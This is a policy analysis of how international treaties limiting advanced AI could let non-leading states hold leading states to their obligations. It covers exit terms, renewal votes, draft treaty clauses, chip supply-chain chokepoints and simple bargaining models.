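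Duties that survive withdrawal can last much longer than the notice period. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. In the bargaining model used earlier, the leader lost 40 if the treaty ended and would concede 15 to prevent that. If the treaty's benefits continued for two years after the others left, the threatened loss would still count for about 32 at a yearly discount factor of 0.9. If they continued for twenty years, it would count for less than 5, and the leader could safely refuse to concede 15. A short period of surviving duties therefore restrains a departing leader without much reducing the force of the weaker parties' threat to leave.

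Drafters could also give leading states and weaker members different exit terms. Leading states might have to give two years' notice, while a weaker member could leave within a month if an independent panel found that a leading state had broken its promise. Governments have accepted unequal duties before, but in the NPT the strong states got the lighter ones. Here the leading states would have to accept the heavier ones, and would probably do so only if they badly needed the weaker members.

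### Leaving together

A leading state loses very little when one small country withdraws. Suppose a hundred weaker states belong to the treaty in the model, and the leader's loss of 40 is spread evenly across them. The leader then loses 0.4 with each departure, so at least 38 states would have to leave before its loss exceeded the 15 it is refusing to concede.

Weaker states could sign a pledge to leave that takes effect only if at least 38 of them sign, so that none risks leaving alone. The leader would try to persuade some of them to stay, and if 45 had signed, it would need to win over eight to bring the number below 38. An advantage of collective withdrawal over an extension vote is that it requires only an ordinary right to leave, not a special clause or majority. But the treaty usually stays in force among the remaining members, and the states that leave lose whatever benefits it still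 gave them.

In January 2024 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced their withdrawal from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. Four weeks later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger and asked all three to reconsider. It also cited humanitarian reasons for lifting the sanctions, so the joint announcement may not have been decisive. The three countries left anyway in January 2025.

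### Suspending particular duties

A weaker party can also stay in the treaty and suspend some of its duties until the leading state performs its own. It gives up less this way than by leaving, and it can easily reverse the decision. Since general treaty law does not normally let a state withdraw from only part of a treaty, the drafters of an AI treaty would need to say which duties members may suspend and when.

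Trade law offers the best evidence that this can work. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to suspend trade and intellectual property obligations towards the United States over illegal American cotton subsidies. Before Brazil did so, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to settle the case. The payments compensated Brazil while the United States kept its subsidies for several years. Antigua and Barbuda won a similar case over online gambling, but the arbitrators let it suspend only $21 million a year in obligations, and more than a decade later it still had no settlement. Both countries had the right to retaliate, but only Brazil could do enough damage to make the United States pay.

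The suspension also has to hurt the state that broke its promise. Iran's suspension of its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal instead put pressure on the deal's European members, which could not supply what the United States was withholding. The deal allowed Iran to stop performing "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned, which they did after the United States left in 2018. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits in steps about sixty days apart, and offered to reverse them if the European members delivered the promised trade. The Europeans set up a payment channel, but it completed only one transaction because their companies feared American penalties.

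A leading state can also suspend only some of its treaty obligations. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, alleging American violations, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the warhead limits. The United States could no longer use inspections to check whether it did. An AI treaty that let members suspend payments, market access or technical cooperation would need to rule out suspending inspections of the leading states, because a leading state would probably suspend those first.

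## What draft AI agreements say about duration, review and exit

Researchers outside government have drafted several agreements to limit advanced AI, and most would last indefinitely. The researchers worry that the limits might end before anyone knows how to build more powerful systems safely. None of the drafts discussed here gives non-leading states a renewal vote meant to make the leading states keep their obligations.

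The earliest draft borrows heavily from the NPT. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Members would also promise to negotiate in good faith to end any AI arms race, in wording close to that of Article VI, the NPT's disarmament article, and to cooperate in good faith to share the benefits of safe AI. The cap would give the leading states one precise obligation, which is more than the nuclear-weapon states have under Article VI. Their promise to share benefits would be as hard to enforce as Article VI.

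*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Its exact wording therefore matters less than its general approach.

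Finke recommends a term, a way to relax the limits and an exit clause, but does not offer a full treaty. Governments have also adopted a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on training, does not cover national defence and lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security.

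| Clause | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years | No end date |
| Renewal | Not needed | Not needed | Two more years, if the parties agree | Not needed |
| Who decides on changes | A future agency adjusts the cap | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The parties, on a new body's proposal | Every party must accept an amendment |
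| Review | Conference at least once a year | Conference every three years | Decision after five years | Conference of the parties, with national reports |
| Withdrawal | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Extraordinary events, twelve months' notice | Extraordinary events, four months' notice | No reason needed, about three months' notice |
| Duties on or after exit | None | Give up large chip clusters; stay open to protective actions | None proposed | None |
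| What a weaker party could do if a leader defaulted | Negotiate or leave | Complain to the Council, impose sanctions, take protective actions or leave | Refuse an extension or leave | Raise it at the conference or leave |

### A permanent treaty run by two states

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the recommendations of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

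The Council could also amend the agreement by consensus. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The commentary on the agreement describes major revisions as needing substantial support from the parties, but the article itself requires only the Council's agreement. The United States and China could therefore raise the training limits without any other member's consent. Even the NPT requires a majority of all its parties to approve an amendment.

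The paper calls for a Council that reflects who can build frontier AI, and argues that the agreement can respond faster if fewer states have to approve a change. According to the paper, the Council might later admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. A country that makes an essential component might be able to bargain for a seat before joining, but most countries could not.

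Every member could attend the review conference, which would assess the agreement "with a view to assuring" that its purposes are being realised, the same phrase as in the NPT. The conference would meet every three years instead of the NPT's five because AI changes quickly, and the drafters think the interval may need to be shorter still. It would have no power to amend the agreement or end it.

If a weaker party suspects that the United States is running a secret training project, it notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the weaker party can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at 24 hours' notice. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, and the articles on the Council and on disputes don't require an accused member to abstain, so the United States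 can block an inspection of itself.

These inspections are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention sets the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The same rule in an AI treaty would give a weaker party much more power to expose a leading state, without the need for an expiry date.

The draft relies mainly on the two leading states, the United States and China, to police each other. Each runs its own verification programme and receives all the information the technical body collects. This might work well while they remain rivals, since China would have a strong reason to expose American cheating. It would protect the weaker parties much less if the two agreed to ignore each other's violations or to loosen the limits for themselves.

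A weaker party would have one remedy that does not depend on the Council's approval. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state, including another party, that is trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. Such sanctions are the more realistic option for a small country, which is unlikely to attack an American or Chinese data centre. But they too would be aimed at dangerous development, and Article XII gives no remedy to a country that has not received the access to AI infrastructure it was promised.

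### The cost of leaving

Under the same draft, a departing state has its twelve months' notice period to remove all large chip clusters from its territory or disable them. A cluster counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. The state must also give up equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still take protective actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

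The authors want these barriers because one country's exit could lead others to leave and join a race. They acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT despite the consequences, and that their conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one way to avoid military conflict, because a state that feared superintelligence might otherwise attack a country it believed was building it.

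A weaker party that left would lose its AI computing capacity. Its departure might do very little harm to the leading states. MIRI argues that a coalition can prevent superintelligence without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A leading state would formally face the same exit terms, but only the other leading state could plausibly make it hand over its data centres.

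Under the withdrawal article on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, the treaty's own agency supervises the removal of the chips and approves who controls them afterwards, whereas Scher and colleagues give that approval to the Executive Council. The difference could matter to weaker parties because a separate agency could be more neutral, though this would depend on who appointed its staff.

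Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers that they left out of the text. Each leading state could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The leading states could also put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Hosting this infrastructure would give some weaker parties leverage, as hosting American bases did for the Philippines.

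### A five-year term

Finke is the only one of these authors to propose a fixed term. Strict limits would apply from the start, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which members could safely relax them. The parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they had not done so after five years, they could agree to extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

Finke does not specify what would happen if the members agreed on neither an extension nor a move to the next phase. Since the term is five years, the treaty would presumably end, which makes this a red light rule with consensus. He assumes that the members would be China and the NATO states, so both Luxembourg and the United States could end the limits by refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could instead approve the move to the next phase. If the subset were the United States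 and China, the weaker parties would lose their votes.

Finke rates several conditions for relaxing or ending an agreement on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition is met only when members have adequately dealt with the risks of advanced AI. Verifiability means members can tell unambiguously whether it has been met. Sovereignty is a state's freedom to change its mind, and precedent is the condition's record in earlier treaties.

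| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

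He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed limit does badly on accuracy because a date has no connection with progress in safety. He still recommends one as a stopgap, since nobody yet knows how to write a good condition based on safety research. None of the four criteria measures whether the leading states have performed their duties to other members, so his ratings are of little use for judging a fixed term as a source of leverage.

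He also warns that developers who expect the treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for larger training runs. Members might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the treaty harder to enforce. Companies and other interested groups could also concentrate their lobbying around the end date. Weaker parties could do the same, but AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying and much to gain from a lapse.

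The two drafts set different notice periods for withdrawal. Finke proposes four months so that members can respond in time if a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train a system at the permitted limit. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. He would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues propose a year to allow time to remove the departing state's chips.

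Finke's account of why leading states would comply also matters for weaker parties. He assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so a leading state that broke the treaty would mainly lose reputation. A good reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he regards this as uncertain. If they gained little from that trade, a leading state might care less what other members thought of it, whether or not those members had a vote.

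### When a lapse is the danger

Scher and colleagues prefer an unlimited term because they don't know how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but think it might not be enough. Leaders can end an unlimited agreement if they later decide that a shorter halt was sufficient. A lapse would be much harder to reverse, because controlling a dangerous system once it has been trained would require more invasive measures than preventing its training.

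A lapse could also become dangerous quickly. The draft agreement lets countries keep AI chips in monitored facilities so that people can go on using existing systems. According to the paper, a state that broke the agreement could use those chips to start building superintelligence before others had time to respond. A state could do the same as soon as the agreement expired.

This conflicts with using renewal as leverage, because the weaker parties would be threatening the very outcome that the treaty exists to prevent.

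The earlier bargaining example shows how much this weakens the threat. The weaker group's payoffs were 40 from a treaty the leader ignored, 55 from one the leader honoured and 30 from a lapse, so it should have voted no if it thought the chance of the better treaty was above 40 per cent. Suppose a lapse also creates a risk of catastrophe that the group values at a loss of 100. A lapse is then worth −70, and the group should vote no only if it thinks the chance of the better treaty is above 88 per cent.

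If the leader fears the catastrophe as much as the group does, it has more reason to concede, but it also knows how reluctant the group is to vote no. The group's position is worse if the leader thinks the danger is exaggerated, because the leader can then accept a lapse fairly calmly while the weaker parties believe they are risking everyone's lives. An expiry date therefore favours the side that worries less about AI, which may well be the side building it.

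The value of the threat also depends on which promise the leader has broken. If it has kept to the training cap but withheld promised access to AI systems, ending the treaty would remove the cap to punish a much less dangerous failure. If it has broken the cap, much of the treaty's protection is already gone, so the weaker parties have less to lose by ending it. But the leader also has less to lose, and ending the treaty would free the other leading state from its limits.

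These arguments assume that a lapse would restart dangerous development. Fixed terms are easier to defend for a treaty about sharing AI tools or reporting incidents, which could expire without much risk. The case for permanence is strongest for a cap on frontier training, which also constrains the leading states most.

### The case against a club

A permanent treaty carries risks for countries that have no say in how it is run. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. She notes that proposals relying on a "club" of technologically advanced states risk creating or deepening global stratification, a criticism others have also made of the nuclear regime. She also cites one account in which the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw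 the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving China the same powers as the United States, and they accept that their plan would cede the American lead. But the agreement could lock in the gap between the leading states and everyone else. Countries could keep using models trained before it took effect, including some that exceed the new cap, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A country that joined without a comparable model could not train one on the same scale, so the cap would work rather like the NPT's cut-off date of 1967. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which narrows the gap, but many of the most capable models cannot be downloaded.

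The rules for smaller training runs are unequal too, because they would give the United States and China an approval power that other countries lack. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. A Brazilian university, for example, might need permission from both governments to train a medium-sized model.

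Weaker states might also join after the main decisions had been made. The paper sketches one possible route in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and test inspection methods on each other, and other countries then adopt rules based on that experience. If those other countries wanted a majority vote on inspections or amendments, they would probably have to ask for it before the United States and China had settled on a system that suited them both.

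Giving more countries a seat on the Council would not be enough, because it acts by consensus and every new member could block inspections and amendments, including on behalf of an ally. The weaker parties would gain more from a rule that bars an accused state from voting on its own case, or one that lets a majority of all members order an inspection. Such rules could make the leading states more accountable without putting the training cap at risk, but they would also make the treaty less attractive to the two states whose participation it depends on.

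### Pressure from outside the treaty

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a binding agreement that countries without leading AI programmes could start without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. These thresholds are intended to be high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one.

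Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on which kinds of AI research were too dangerous. A state that conducted such research outside an agreed verification system would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The proposal is meant to work alongside technical rules such as those in MIRI's draft.

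The authors' summary sets no fixed term or renewal vote for the agreement. Members would instead press the leading states by threatening to withhold trade, while any limits on training stayed in force. This avoids the conflict between safety and leverage, because carrying out the threat would make dangerous development harder rather than remove the limits on it.

Members would impose the penalties together, so that any retaliation fell on all of them, not just the first country to act. A superpower could still try to win them over separately, as the United States did with non-aligned states before the 1995 NPT decision. The authors also think the agreement would have to come early. Once a superpower believed superintelligence was close, it might accept even complete economic isolation for a chance at permanent dominance.

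### A vote on relaxing the limits

Weaker parties could also have a vote on relaxing the training cap, with the cap staying in force unless they approved a change, so voting no would preserve the treaty's protection. No draft proposes this as a way to enforce the leaders' duties, but Finke considers a similar arrangement in which the limits could end only once a global AI project had been created. He notes that if the project had to include a particular state, that state would have considerable influence over how long the limits lasted.

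A leading state that wanted to train larger models would need the other members' approval, which they could withhold until it provided the access or inspections it had promised. This threat would be more credible than a threat to let the treaty lapse, because carrying it out would deprive the weaker parties only of the benefits of more capable AI. It would not work against a leader that was content with the existing cap, and a leader that badly wanted to exceed the cap could still withdraw.

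Before the vote, a leading state might also offer other members access to advanced models in exchange for approving an unsafe relaxation, and a government that had waited years for that access might accept. To prevent this, the treaty could require a technical body to certify that the change was safe before the members voted, so that neither could approve it alone. Scher and colleagues propose such a body, but its recommendations would go to the United States and China for approval, not to the other members.

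## What non-leading states could withhold, and how fast AI changes the bargain

A vote on an AI treaty gives the weaker parties little leverage if the leading states can do without them. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) estimate that the United States and China account for more than 90 per cent of the world's computing power. But neither country makes everything it needs to build more, and a few other states supply much of what they lack.

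### Who holds the inputs

Some steps in making an AI chip have only one or two suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, advanced packaging (which joins a processor to its memory) 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, compared with 1,410 for cloud computing.

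The replacement times in this table are rough judgements, based mainly on how long similar machines and factories have taken to develop.

| What others could withhold | Main holders | Could the leading states replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | Netherlands, with German and American parts | Probably not within ten years |
| Advanced processors and packaging | Taiwan, and to a lesser extent South Korea | Partly, in about five years |
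| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea; an American company also makes it | Partly, in a few years |
| Ultra-pure materials and other machinery | Japan | Partly, in several years |
| Data-centre sites and energy | Gulf states and many others | Yes, in months to a few years |
| Market access | European Union, India, Japan | Not the lost sales, but both have large home markets |
| A promise not to build frontier AI | Europe, Japan and South Korea, if they pooled their money | They hardly need it at present |

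The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It began investing in the technology around 1996, but chipmakers did not use it for large-scale production until about 2019. Canon's rival method stamps patterns onto silicon, but the stamps wear out too quickly, according to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The United States is slowly reducing its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC announced an advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

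These inputs give other states more leverage over the United States than over China. The Netherlands already withholds EUV machines from China, so it can't threaten to stop selling them, but it could stop selling the older deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, 70 per cent of which went to China in 2024. China has leverage of its own because it produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It has also suspended its export controls on rare earths, but only until 10 January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*.

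Most countries hold none of the scarce inputs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than fifty points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65 per cent of the market, but the same few regions dominate most of them. In the 170-member treaty imagined earlier, a majority was 86 votes. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany would have four between them, and Taiwan might have none, because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

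Chip supplies would continue if the treaty lapsed, because ASML would keep selling its machines unless the Dutch government forbade it. An expiry date would therefore threaten supply only if the exporting states had linked their exports to the vote. Those states would also have to be ready to stop supply altogether, since an export tax would be a weak threat. Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one input hardly changes the cost of the finished product.

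### Sites, markets and the promise not to compete

A country that hosts data centres can switch them off, and their owners cannot move them. But the owners can build the next one elsewhere, sometimes within months. The Gulf states have a further problem because Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war, as Tech Policy Press notes. Those strikes give companies a reason to spread their sites.

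Any government can ban a foreign model, but few have rules they could use to bargain over its design. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires a developer to evaluate its model.

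Researchers disagree about how far the EU's rules change what developers do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documentation for Europe at little cost. The counterargument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly concerns the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be expensive. If both arguments are right about the rules they describe, weaker parties should make market access depend on changes to the model, because a developer could meet a paperwork requirement without changing its conduct.

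A promise not to build frontier AI is worth less than the non-nuclear states' promise under the NPT, because so few countries could afford to break it. Reed reports the analyst Anton Leicht's estimate that a frontier model built jointly by allied countries would cost about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. If costs kept rising at that rate, the model would cost $900 billion after a two-year treaty term and $1.5 trillion after a five-year one. Countries that had abstained would therefore find it harder to take back their promise at each renewal.

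### What ASML was worth to the Dutch

From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales of immersion machines to China. Dylan, who formerly worked on policy at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch leverage, and found some signs that it had. American officials described the US export controls of October 2022 as a "down payment" for allied cooperation. The two governments agreed on limits in January 2023, yet ASML reportedly shipped 21 machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

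Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences after the Americans complained about the shipments. The United States could also have used a stronger measure, its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's EUV machines need a light source built in San Diego and a licence from the US Department of Energy. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. The main reason they gave was President Biden's wish to work with allies, which another president might not share.

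This is a limited test, because the Dutch were resisting an American demand and never threatened to cut off the chip factories that American companies use. Former American officials may also understate how much they worried. Still, a threat that the stronger side barely considers is unlikely to change its policy.

Dylan argues that a state needs three things for real leverage: an input the leading state cannot easily replace, a smaller loss than the leading state would suffer, and the ability to withstand retaliation. Of these, the Netherlands clearly has only the input. A coalition might do better, and *The Future's Not Set* suggests that middle powers pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to frontier models. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market scale to keep some bargaining power.

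But these states also depend on the United States and on each other. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that American chip designers need Asian factories, which need foreign equipment and materials. Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and Taiwan depends on American arms, so retaliation could go well beyond trade.

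### How quickly the leading states can retaliate

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them. The order, described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

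Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known time the US has used export controls against a specific frontier model.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic thought the problem was minor. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to give more partners,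 including foreign ones, access to Mythos 5.

The commitments that accompanied the settlement were mainly to the US government, which would get expanded access to new models before release. DW reports that Lutnick's letter also required Anthropic to look for and address security risks. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic mentioned no exemption for allies in its account of the order.

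The US government can sometimes limit access to an AI model without a formal order. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The June order did less damage than a permanent cut-off would. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the company found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaws were unremarkable, and the test covered only routine security work. A country that relied on Mythos 5 for harder tasks would have had no ready substitute.

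The United States can cut off other countries' access to chips as well as models. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and American export controls can cover those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Chips already delivered would continue to work, which would also protect the leading states if others withheld new supplies. If chips last four years and their ages are evenly spread, a leading state that received no new ones would still have about half its stock after two years. The loss would matter sooner if its rival could still buy chips. A leading state can cut off foreign access to its models within hours, while withholding chip-making equipment might take years to have its full effect.

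### Partners in the American supply chain

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories called the protection of sensitive AI technologies and infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security. All ten countries take part in Pax Silica, an American-led programme on technology supply chains. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groups.

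If South Korea withheld memory chips to make the United States comply with an AI treaty, it would cause the kind of disruption it had just agreed in the declaration to help prevent. The declaration therefore makes a joint refusal to renew somewhat less likely, at least among the states whose exports matter most. The effect is probably modest, because the signatories made no binding commitment and did not mention treaty votes, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed.

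The way the United States runs Pax Silica may be a bigger obstacle. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. The United States could use these agreements to reward governments one at a time, as it did before the 1995 NPT decision. But Bean finds few tangible results so far and thinks the programme will suffer unless partners see clear benefits. Partners could ask for better treaty terms as one of those benefits. Draudt-Véjares and Lee describe South Korea's policy as aligning with the United States to build leverage, so closer ties might eventually strengthen South Korea's position.

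### Treaty clocks and the pace of AI

The balance could also change a great deal between votes. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's measure for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

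| Treaty clock | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke's notice period) | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues' notice period) | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years (Scher and colleagues' review interval) | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years (Finke's term) | About 33,000-fold | About 380-fold |

These figures extrapolate a trend. At the faster rate, if models can do 16-hour tasks now, in five years they would do tasks that take a person more than 250 working years, and nobody knows whether the trend could continue that far. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not treat its newer results of June 2026 as robust. A working treaty that capped training would also slow progress, although better methods could still improve models below the cap.

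Even at the slower rate, the leading states might need the others much less by the first renewal of a treaty with a five-year term. That is a reason for short terms and for requiring the leading states to meet their obligations early, while they still need the other members. The treaty could also require a review whenever a developer passes a stated capability level. Training compute would be a more practical trigger than task length, because inspectors can count chips, while METR's tests of task length are already too easy for the strongest models.

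But frequent votes have drawbacks. Diplomats need time to prepare, and each vote gives a leading state another chance to buy off members or let the treaty lapse. The leaders' position may not improve steadily. A leading state might value a cap more at the next vote if rivals have caught up with it. Dylan expects ASML to become a tighter bottleneck as demand for computing power grows, which could strengthen the Netherlands and its partners even as models improve.

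### A two-year term with staged benefits

One possible design separates the training cap, which would have no end date, from an exchange of benefits with a two-year term. The leading states would owe inspections and model access. The other members would owe exports of chip-making equipment and memory, along with approval to sell AI services in their markets. It would work as follows:

- Every three months, inspectors report on whether each leading state has performed. If it has, the other members release its next instalment of exports and approvals.
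- An annual review adjusts the instalments, and any member can call one earlier if a developer passes an agreed training threshold.
- Before the two years end, the members vote on the exchange under a majority red light rule. If they don't renew it, the exchange ends but the cap remains.

The earlier bargaining example can test this. The leader lost 15 by delivering on its promise and 40 if the agreement lapsed, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Now suppose its loss from a lapse also shrinks by an illustrative 30 per cent a year as the leader comes to need the others less.

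| Time to vote | Discounted loss, constant dependence | Discounted loss, shrinking dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36.0 | 25.2 |
| 2 years | 32.4 | 15.9 |
| 3 years | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| 5 years | 23.6 | 4.0 |

The leader delivers only if the discounted loss is at least 15, so the longest workable term falls from just over nine years to just over two. A two-year term works once, but a second would fail because the discounted loss would be only 7.8. Cutting the second term to one year would raise the loss to 12.3, which is still below 15.

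Staged benefits remain effective somewhat longer. If the other members divide benefits worth 40 into eight quarterly instalments, each is worth 5 to the leader at the start, and the leader has to give up about 1.9 to earn one. With the same 30 per cent decline, the leader would keep complying until about nine months into the second term. After that, the other members would have to ask for less or offer more. If the leader defaulted earlier, they would lose at most one instalment.

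Exporters would find quarterly instalments hard to manage because ASML makes only about seventy EUV machines a year and chipmakers plan factories years ahead. The members could more easily provide servicing in stages, since ASML's engineers work on site after the machines are delivered. The members should also ask for some benefits that a leading state cannot withdraw quickly, such as chips on their own territory. Copies of advanced models would be even harder to withdraw, but other countries or criminals might steal them. If the United States used its foreign direct product rule in response to a withheld instalment, a single exporter would probably give in, so the exporting states would need to agree beforehand to withhold together.
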